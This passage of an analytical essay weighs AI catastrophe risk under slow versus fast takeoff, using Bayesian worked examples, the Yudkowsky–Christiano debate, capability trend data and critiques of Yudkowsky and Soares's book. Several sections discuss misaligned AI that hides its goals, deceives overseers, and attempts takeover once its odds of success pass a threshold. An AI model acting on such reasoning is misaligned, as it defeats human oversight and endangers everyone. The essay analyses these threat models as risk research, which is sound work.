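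That is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. *What failure looks like* also mentions populist pushes for reform. Both accounts include opposition and predict that it will lose. But Jedlička has found the weakest step, because people losing their wages can still vote for a while, and how they would vote is much harder to predict than whether a company will buy cheaper labour. He doesn't offer this as reassurance, because he thinks the public's reaction could itself be sudden and disruptive.

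A premise shared by all the slow routes limits their combined risk. Suppose there are four slow routes, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Now suppose that the routes can end in catastrophe only if society is generally bad at correcting faults in AI, that there is a 20% chance it is, and that each route then independently has a 50% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is only about 19%, and it can't exceed 20% however many routes are added. If better institutions halve the chance that society is bad at correcting faults, they also halve the combined risk.

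However, a society may find it hard to correct every kind of fault well. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows On Theory, points out that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might keep them from terrorists but would also concentrate power. A society that corrects faults quickly could still choose badly between these two risks.

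### Do the slow stories bring sudden gains back in?

Some stories about slow takeoff involve an arms race in which governments neglect safety because they are desperate to be first. If progress is gradual, the runner-up stays close behind, so this desperation needs an explanation. Coming second might be unpleasant, but it would rarely justify gambling with everybody's lives. The gamble makes more sense if each government expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage within weeks, which is a premise of the fast-takeoff argument.

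The expectation of a fast takeoff could be dangerous even if it were false, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might attack first. An argument about this kind of race therefore depends on powerful people expecting a fast takeoff, whether or not one happens. If steady progress persuaded them that being first was worth less, the danger should fall.

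Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only ordinary competition. If a country that limits AI grows at 3% a year while its neighbour grows at 5%, then after ten years its economy is about a sixth smaller than it would have been at the neighbour's rate. That is politically painful even if nobody expects a sudden victory, and this version of competition really is independent of takeoff speed.

The risk in Critch's stories about war depends partly on speed. In one, two countries build systems that automatically answer an attack with total retaliation, and a false alarm kills everyone. That could happen without superintelligence, but Critch also noted that slower wars give people more chances to make peace.

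### Is losing influence the same as dying?

Christiano's first mechanism ends with humanity spread to the stars and its present values one force among many. Many people would regret that outcome, but it isn't what they imagine when they hear warnings about AI catastrophe. The outcome of his second mechanism is much closer to what they imagine.

Kulveit and colleagues made a similar distinction. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthy and comfortable but no longer steer the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and other necessities because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path to absolute disempowerment, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive. The step from comfort to hunger needs a separate argument, because a society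 of very rich machines could feed eight billion people with a small share of its wealth if anyone with power wanted it to.

Both kinds of disempowerment count as catastrophe if they are permanent and people can no longer overrule the systems that run their world. But a definition that broad can hide a large change in the predicted probability of extinction, which is the number someone needs if she wants to know whether her children will be alive. Suppose the 0.6 probability of catastrophe after fast takeoff is all extinction, while the 0.2 after slow takeoff is 0.05 extinction and 0.15 permanent loss of influence. The total probability of catastrophe is still 0.40, and the total probability of extinction is 0.325. If takeoff is certain to be slow, catastrophe falls to 0.2 and extinction to 0.05.

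Some estimates don't separate how likely a catastrophe is from how bad it would be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that failing to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, and added that he had more or less made the number up. That figure could reflect either a 10% chance of losing all of the future's potential value or a certain loss of a tenth of it.

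### What if AI is a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view on which catastrophe no longer follows if fast takeoff is dropped. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly and under human control. Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, even if laboratories improved it quickly.

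They also answered each of the main reasons for expecting a slow disaster. They argued that a system would have to do well in minor jobs before anybody trusted it with an important one, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early. They regarded deception by AI as an important engineering problem that developers could work on like any other. On competition, they pointed to self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents and the more cautious Waymo survived.

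Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a slow transition would be harmless. They think inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power become more important once people stop focusing on sudden catastrophe. But it would be wrong to attribute a figure for P(D|S) to them, because they have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that people were adopting AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggested, even in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Doctors and lawyers, for example, were already consulting chatbots without waiting for a hospital or law firm to redesign its procedures.

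Two more replies come from the slow-takeoff stories. First, an influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described would behave well in minor jobs to get important ones. Second, competition rewarded Waymo's caution because a car crash is easy to see and easy to blame on somebody. Gradual disempowerment involves no comparable event. Each company that replaces its staff saves money, and the loss of human influence is spread across everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is good evidence about harms with a visible cause, but much weaker evidence about harms without one.

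In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Then, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project that AI able to outdo people at practically everything would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. So their disagreement with the case-split begins at statement 1. They doubt that either kind of takeoff is coming soon, and if one did come, much of their reassurance would no longer apply.

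## How far should evidence of gradual progress lower the estimate?

In the case-split, someone who became certain that takeoff would be slow lowered her estimate from 0.4 to 0.2. Nobody can be certain of that yet, because AI has improved fairly gradually so far but could still jump next year. Gradual progress should therefore lower her estimate by less, and she can calculate the amount with Bayes' theorem once she has estimated how likely that progress would be under each kind of takeoff.

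### Conservation of expected evidence

In 2007 Yudkowsky gave the name "conservation of expected evidence" to a standard theorem, which is also known, as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes, as the law of total expectation. Let E be the observation that progress has been gradual so far, with D for catastrophe as before. Either E is true or it isn't, so the probability of catastrophe splits into two parts:

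P(D) = P(D and E) + P(D and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(D and E) equals P(E)P(D|E), and the same goes for "not E". Substituting both gives

P(D) = P(E)P(D|E) + P(not E)P(D|not E)

Today's estimate is therefore a weighted average of the estimate a person would hold after seeing a jump and the one she would hold after seeing none. An average can't be lower than both numbers, so if a jump would have raised her estimate, the absence of a jump has to lower it.

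Someone who breaks this rule can lose money on trades that offer her no chance of gain. Suppose she gives catastrophe a probability of 0.40 today, and would raise it to 0.53 after a jump but leave it at 0.40 if progress stayed gradual. She sells a friend, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if catastrophe happens. If there is a jump, she values the ticket at 53 cents, and he sells it back to her at a profit of 13 cents. If progress stays gradual, he sells it back for 40 cents and they both break even.

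One of Yudkowsky's examples was Earl Warren, who argued during the Second World War that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. Warren would presumably have counted sabotage as evidence of a plot too, but sabotage and its absence can't both be evidence of the same plot. Someone makes the same mistake if they find a jump in AI ability alarming and also find steady progress alarming because they assume a jump must follow it.

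### A worked update

Take the same person, who started with even odds on fast takeoff (F) and slow takeoff (S) and put the risks at 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose she would expect gradual progress up to now with probability 0.9 if takeoff is going to be slow, and 0.5 if it is going to be fast. (These are illustrative figures too.) Before looking, she has four possibilities:

| | Gradual so far | A jump already | Total |
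|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

She then sees that progress has been gradual, which eliminates the second column. The probability of a fast takeoff is now 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. If E matters to catastrophe only because of what it implies about the type of takeoff, her new estimate is

P(D|E) = 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.34

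If there had been a jump, the probability of a fast takeoff would have risen to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and her estimate would have risen to about 0.53. These figures satisfy the theorem, since 0.70 × 0.34 + 0.30 × 0.53 is about 0.40.

The estimate falls only from 0.40 to 0.34 because gradual progress so far is weak evidence against a later jump. Water in a kettle also warms steadily until it boils. In a passage that Econlib (2007) quotes, Yudkowsky says that the absence of an observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation. Fossils rarely form, so a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that an animal didn't exist.

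Everything therefore turns on P(E|F), the probability of gradual progress so far if a fast takeoff is coming. With her other figures unchanged, different values give different results:

| P(E given fast takeoff) | Estimate after gradual progress | Estimate after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Somebody who says that gradual progress hardly affects her estimate is in the bottom row. She can reasonably hold that view, but then a jump shouldn't affect her estimate much either, unless she thought a jump at this stage was very improbable whether takeoff is fast or slow. In that case, a jump could still be strong evidence. If she gives gradual progress a probability of 0.85 under fast takeoff and 0.99 under slow, her estimate falls only to about 0.38 after gradual progress but rises to about 0.58 after a jump. She expected a jump only 8%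 of the time, so the large rise and the small fall balance when weighted by their probabilities.

Applying the same reduction every year would also be a mistake. In the worked example, gradual progress has a probability of 0.9 under slow takeoff and 0.5 under fast takeoff, so it favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1.8. Applying that factor five times would cut the probability of a fast takeoff to about 5%, and the estimate to 0.22. But someone who expects a jump only when AI reaches human level also expects gradual progress in every year before then, so she learns almost nothing from those years. Gradual progress becomes more informative as AI gets closer to human level.

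### When slow is just as bad

If E bears on catastrophe only through the type of takeoff, the change in the estimate can be written as a product:

P(D|E) − P(D) = [P(F|E) − P(F)] × [P(D|F) − P(D|S)]

The first bracket is how much the evidence changes the probability of a fast takeoff. The second is how much more dangerous a fast takeoff is than a slow one. In the example they are about −0.14 and 0.4, and multiplying them gives the fall of nearly 0.06.

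The claim that "slow takeoff is just as bad" means that the second bracket is zero. Someone who never thought speed mattered can consistently hold this view, but then neither gradual progress nor a sudden jump should change her estimate. Someone who gave speed as one of her main reasons for worrying can't consistently hold it unless she has since learned something about slow takeoff.

Suppose she reads about gradual disempowerment, finds the argument convincing, and raises her probability of catastrophe in a slow takeoff from 0.2 to 0.3. Her overall estimate after gradual progress is then about 0.41, almost exactly where she started. The new argument alone would have raised it to 0.45, and the evidence of gradual progress lowered it by about four points. An onlooker would find this hard to tell apart from stubbornness, so it helps a great deal if she reports the two changes separately.

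### When gradual progress is bad news

The argument so far treats E only as evidence about which type of takeoff is coming. Gradual progress could also make a given type of takeoff more dangerous, and if that effect is large enough, E should raise the estimate.

If weaker AI speeds up research, as Christiano expects, gradual progress might lead to powerful AI earlier, leaving people less time to prepare. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect powerful AI later, counting from the present, so it isn't clear that gradual progress means earlier arrival. Gradual progress also tends to leave several companies near the front, and a careful company then has to keep up with careless ones. In a very fast takeoff, by contrast, one safe system might be enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

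Hardware may matter most, because years of steady improvement attract money for data centres. If a crucial discovery follows, its owner can immediately run it on an enormous stock of chips. Someone who made the same discovery in 2010 would have had to wait for factories to build that many chips.

Suppose that for this reason a fast takeoff after years of gradual progress has a 0.8 chance of ending in catastrophe. The average for fast takeoff was 0.6, and half of it came from worlds with an early jump, so the figure for those worlds must be 0.4. Slow takeoff stays at 0.2. The estimate after gradual progress is now

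0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.41

and the estimate after an early jump would have been about 0.37. The sign has reversed. This is a coherent view, but anyone who holds it has to accept that an early jump would have been mildly good news, which is not something that people worried about AI often say.

The same reasoning justifies a much smaller increase in risk for slow takeoff. In the example, gradual progress was 90% likely if takeoff is slow, so observing it can't raise the risk in that branch above 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Someone who now puts that risk at 0.3 must have some reason other than gradual progress.

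### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Much of the argument was about what I have been calling P(E|F).

Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons for thinking that smooth progress could come before an abrupt end was that small changes in ability can cause large changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, but once it can hide the remaining 5%, it has good reason to act.

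Another reason was regulation. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely affect the economy. He expected rules and bureaucracy to keep AI from raising economic output much until some system was powerful enough to get around them.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are built in much the same way, but humans have travelled to the Moon and chimpanzees have developed nothing close to the technology needed. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so that ability could change abruptly as a by-product of something else. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case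 still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Christiano argued that if one system can improve itself enormously in a day, then years earlier there should have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first. He expected AI to double the pace of AI research over perhaps a year, then double it again in six months, and again in three. He thought abrupt gains were common in neglected areas but rare where many well-funded groups had already made the easy improvements. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, looked like a jump to Yudkowsky, but to Christiano it looked like the result of a large laboratory entering a field previously left mostly to individual programmers.

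He also complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted nothing unusual until the very end. When he asked whether it would be surprising if AI had become a big deal ten years later without anything like human-level general intelligence, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. That answer is close to the bottom row of the table. It means that smooth progress counts little against the fast-takeoff view, but it also limits how much jagged progress can support it. Yudkowsky had said earlier in the same exchange that AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 surprised people who shared Hanson's outlook. If those advances counted in favour of his view, a decade without such advances would have had to count against it. Christiano similarly argued that anyone who wants credit for a surprise has to say something in advance.

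Yudkowsky was less interested in what the answer implied for catastrophe itself. He was willing to suppose that AI would double the world economy over four years, but replied that everyone would still die afterwards. For someone who holds that view, the second bracket is near zero, so they can consistently ignore the curves. The view is in slight tension with his position in 2008, when he agreed with Hanson that factors affecting the shape of takeoff bear on how much people should worry.

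### The Olympiad forecast

The two men then tried to find something to bet on. Christiano writes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they could find nothing that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, that they clearly disagreed about, and that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky had named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until it was too late to collect.

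Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave that an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

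In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit for each session, and that the contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but had needed two or three days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. OpenAI announced that its model had solved the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that his forecast about gold had gone against him. His 4% forecast did better, because neither company's model solved the sixth and hardest problem.

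Yudkowsky gave the outcome a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 2. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's, other things being equal. Christiano had called this "1 bit of epistemic credit" in advance. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain much more from the success, which both thought improbable, than to lose from the failure they both expected, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

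A factor of two is probably too much. When a reader objected to it, Christiano agreed that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. The ratio also compares only their two forecasts. One commenter on Christiano's post had bet a play-money market on the question down from 58% to 40%. Yudkowsky's 16% was worse than a forecast of 40% by a factor of 2.5.

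Christiano had also said that if AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because that would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual increases in model size. With the illustrative risks of 0.6 and 0.2, this would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 0.32 to 0.40. But he also wrote that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine and there was no trend to extrapolate. That makes it hard to see why the result should raise the probability of a hard takeoff by twenty points.

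The details of the contest make the result look even less like a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before, while the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. Two months earlier, Google had announced that a version of its model had solved a problem from the American olympiad that was harder than any of the five. Reliability was the main improvement, since the models had one attempt at each problem and made no logical slips. Thirty-five points was also just enough for gold. Gradual progress can look sudden when it crosses a threshold like that, because people remember the day it happened.

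But a member of OpenAI's staff, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), called the result "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". This is evidence that progress is hard to forecast, even for insiders, and smooth progress is less reassuring if nobody knows how far it will have gone in a year.

### How smooth has progress been?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, o1 (December 2024) at 142 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put that model at 167. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took about thirteen months, so the faster rate seems to have held, and no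 single model scored far above the trend.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at three and a half minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

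The METR chart stops being useful in the range where it would be most interesting. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the next model had jumped to a month, the chart could not have shown it, so the absence of a visible jump above 16 hours is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

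ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. It is a set of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30% for that model, and its *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The whole rise took less than six months. On the same day as the 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that runs a model and manages what it remembers, so changing the harness alone added 37 points.

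Someone with Christiano's view can say that ARC-AGI-3 was new, that abrupt gains are normal on benchmarks developers have barely worked on, and that the broad measures, which are the ones that matter, are smooth. Someone with Yudkowsky's view can say that a broad measure would look smooth even if individual skills jumped. Suppose an index averages a hundred skills, and each month a different one goes from useless to perfect overnight. The index rises by one point a month for about eight years. If the skill that matters is doing AI research without help, or deceiving an overseer, its jump would hardly show.

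I think the second reply is correct about the index and is a good reason not to put P(E|F) as low as 0.1. But if a smooth average is compatible with everything, it can't be evidence for a fast takeoff either, so people who expect one have to identify the particular skill and measure it.

The curves are stronger evidence against an older claim of Yudkowsky's, that an AI that reached the level of a village idiot would pass Einstein very soon afterwards. He argued that people exaggerate the distance between the two, who are very close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. In 2021, Christiano instead expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

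AI improved quickly at mathematics. The scale in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* runs from school arithmetic problems that take a top human six seconds to Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes, and the staff member Willison quotes noted that laboratories were still reporting scores on the first kind in 2024, though they may have continued to do so after the problems had become easy. But an AI that wins an Olympiad medal doesn't have a single position on Yudkowsky's scale. On the first problem of 2025, a human solver can explain in one sentence that removing one side of a triangle of dots leaves a smaller triangle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to their lack of spatial intuition. Eight months after the gold medals, the best models scored close to zero on environments that ordinary people can solve.

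So AI was far above most people at some tasks and far below them at others, for years at a time. We wouldn't expect this from Yudkowsky's picture, and it gave people time to study partly superhuman systems. A defender of the picture can answer that these systems lack whatever makes human intelligence general, and that the quick passage from idiot to Einstein will begin when one of them acquires it. That may be true, but it moves the jump to a point that no capability curve has reached. P(E|F) is then high, so gradual progress can lower the estimate only a little.

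## Does Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky argued for many years that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence would kill everybody, and say this conclusion doesn't depend on how quickly AI reaches that level. Several reviewers who are also worried about AI disagreed. Their exchange with the book's defenders is a good test of whether someone can stop believing in fast takeoff and remain nearly certain of disaster.

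### The argument in steps

The forecaster Peter Wildeford broke the book's case into eight points, which MIRI researcher Max Harms reproduced in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). The last two are about policy. The table lists the first six in shortened form, along with whether takeoff speed could affect each one.

| Step | Could speed matter? |
|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible, and somebody will build it eventually. | Hardly. It matters only that AI doesn't stop near human level. |
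| 2. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and don't understand them well enough to give them chosen values. | Yes. A slow takeoff gives people time to learn. |
| 3. Training for general ability produces goals that don't match human values. | Somewhat. People might notice odd goals in weaker systems and change the training. |
| 4. Almost any goal gives a superintelligence reason to gain power and remove people. | No. |
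| 5. People get only one chance to give it the right values, because failure would kill them. | Yes, and more than anywhere else. |
| 6. So building it would almost certainly cause human extinction, whoever does it. | Only through the earlier steps. |

On step 1, *The Problem* argues that AI would not stay near human level for long. The birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, because it can widen only so far before walking becomes difficult. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. This would take AI past human level whether the chips arrived over a month or over ten years.

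### Endpoints and dragons

Yudkowsky and Soares address slow progress in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page of the book's online supplement. They think it would very likely end in catastrophe, and say their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". For all they know, AI could become dangerous in six months, if fairly dumb systems that think for a very long time turn out to be decent AI researchers. Or the field could stall for six years until someone has some key insight, which then takes another six years to mature.

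In both cases AI keeps improving, and people can't improve themselves fast enough to keep up, so more and more power passes to AI systems. The point of no return comes when any collection of them could take the planet's resources for itself.

It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Anyone can say that an ice cube left in a warm kitchen will melt, without knowing where it will crack first. But the prediction fails if somebody puts the ice back in the freezer, and a slow takeoff gives people years in which they might intervene in a similar way.

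The supplement also argues by analogy that if someone is trying to enslave unfriendly dragons, it hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once fully grown they will exchange a nod and roast their owner. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this analogy and objects that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to tame.

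A more serious problem is that the analogy works only if the dragons stay unfriendly however long their owner works on them. A lion cub raised by hand can be playful for months and still become a dangerous adult, so slow growth doesn't help its owner much. But people turned wolves into dogs by breeding the friendlier ones over thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares need AI to be like the lion, and the analogy gives no reason to think it is.

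### Collier and Harms

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, worries about superintelligent AI but thought the book argued its case badly. Harms quotes and answers an earlier version of her review, which she later revised. In that version she called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and was baffled that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explained why they expected one. She also attacked step 5, the claim that people get one shot. In her view, it assumes that present systems are so unlike superintelligence that work on them is irrelevant. She thought people would have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

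Harms replied that the first four steps don't depend on speed. He granted that slow progress might give people time to learn how to align AI, but said that the systems would still be alien and hard to understand. He also pointed out that the book's long fictional story doesn't contain an intelligence explosion until its AI, Sable, already controls the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument didn't need one.

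Harms illustrated the single shot with a hypothetical asteroid, discovered so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant to that mission, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, working with weaker AI gives people practice on related and probably easier problems, but not a second attempt at the real one.

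Harms is referring to the critical try, the first deployment of a system that could take over if it were misaligned. Harms is right that such a system, if ever built, can be deployed for the first time only once, however gradually AI approaches that point. But this follows from the definition and doesn't show how likely the try is to fail. A surgeon's first unsupervised operation also happens only once, and it usually goes well because the training carries over.

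So the argument depends on the claim that what people learn from weaker AI systems will work on the first system able to take over. Harms recognized this when he wrote that alignment work done on Monday has to remain relevant on Tuesday. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, because the problem is too hard for our civilization even with a decade of smooth progress.

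Collier replied in the comments under Harms's post. She agreed that her wording about the intelligence explosion had been inaccurate, but still thought the book needed a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. In the book's scenario, Sable's developers leave it thinking for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape, which looked to her like a completely new ability and desire. One commenter replied that Sable had the same general kind of abilities as earlier systems and was only better at using them. Collier then asked why, in that case, people couldn't contain Sable using what they had learned from containing the earlier systems.

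The story depends on a sudden jump to the extent that Sable differs from its predecessors. If it differs little, people should have learned a lot from those earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid both problems only if Sable resembles its predecessors in most ways but differs in one way that makes the old lessons fail.

Collier also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because its success would depend on the world as well as on the AI. Stories of AI takeover often rely on engineered biology, but the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could engineer it without many slow experiments in real laboratories. There might therefore be a wide range of capability levels at which AI outperforms every human expert but can't defeat humanity, and the outcome there would depend on how people responded.

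Collier objected mainly to the book's certainty. She agreed that superintelligence would have an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that no current plan can work. In the current version of her review, *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), she writes that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Harms had less to say against this. He described himself as more optimistic than Yudkowsky and accepted that people could reasonably object to Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

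### What changes when an AI can win

The book divides the development of AI into a time before it could kill everyone and a time after. In the second period, engineers have to rely on methods they could test only in the first. A defender of the book wrote in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

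The reason is that an AI's options change even if its abilities grow smoothly. Another commenter there quotes the supplement's example of a co-worker, Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of their country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test of whether he would abuse his power, because the townspeople could still beat him up, and he would know it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gives a similar example in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day will still end up with a general who can stage a coup, and the general's loyalty while he was weak won't show what he will do once he is strong enough.

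Yudkowsky described a change of this kind in 2021. As a made-up example, suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continuing to work for people at 60. It gains by trying once its chance of success passes 60%. If that chance rises by one percentage point a month, the AI's abilities never jump, but it suddenly switches to attempting a takeover after cooperating in every earlier test.

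So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't need a sudden jump in ability if AI systems' behaviour changes suddenly. This requires misaligned systems to wait until they are likely to win, and some might not. An AI that valued its present work a tenth as much as winning would try as soon as its chance of success passed 10%, and would probably fail. Sotala's weak systems, which attack because they expect stronger rivals, wouldn't wait either. Unless nearly all misaligned systems are patient and good at hiding, a gradual takeoff should produce some failed attempts that people can learn from.

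A critic in the same discussion pointed out that there would be many generations of Bobs. The first might do an intern's work, and later ones might manage teams, then run a town and then a province. The betrayal would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which the critic found highly unlikely. He expected failures of increasing size, and thought that if disaster still came, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

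One answer is that people would fix the failures they saw, but couldn't test the last fix on a system able to take over. They might have removed the desire to scheme, or only the signs of it that they knew how to detect. The critic can accept this and still say that years of increasingly serious failures would teach people which fixes keep working. Whether the critic is right depends on how similar each generation of AI is to the next, and we can't infer that from the distinction between before and after AI is able to take over.

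### Shlegeris's two arguments

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, noticed that they switch between two versions of their thesis. The cautious version is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence *with techniques like today's*. The other, stated in their book's title, leaves out that condition. Shlegeris has a lot of sympathy for the cautious version and sees two ways to argue from it to the title's claim.

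One could be called the similar-world argument:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world very like today's, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AI will have little effect first.
3. So everyone will die.

The other could be called the no-difference argument:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
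2. However, it might arrive in a very different world. It could be several decades away, people might have had fairly powerful AI for some time, and researchers might have much more experience of getting AI to do what they want.
3. These differences don't matter to the outcome.
4. So everyone will die.

The similar-world argument relies on fast takeoff. If AI goes from harmless to superintelligent in a week, superintelligence will arrive in much the same world as the week before. Shlegeris made this argument until he changed his mind about takeoff. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now use the no-difference argument, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will come or that weaker AI will be unimportant.

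In the no-difference argument, the claim that the differences don't matter replaces fast takeoff. That claim is mostly a denial of the transfer premise. Researchers would have years of experience with powerful systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to say that this experience wouldn't be enough and that weaker AI couldn't do the missing research. This is a stronger claim than the one it replaced. The similar-world argument requires only that today's methods would fail, while the no-difference argument also requires that every method people would discover and use along the way would fail.

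A series of accidents could frighten governments into banning superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. If nobody built it as a result, the ban could save people without refuting the book. The title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement and would still be true.

Shlegeris thinks the differences do matter, and complains that the book says almost nothing about the question. A Lawfare review also listed what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled. Collier said Shlegeris had helped her explain her own objection, which was that continued progress would change the world before superintelligence arrived, and that this would affect whether alignment succeeded.

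### Is there a critical try at all?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, deny that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off like a tool, but which can't easily take over the world and wipe out humanity either. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people observe the problems and correct them.

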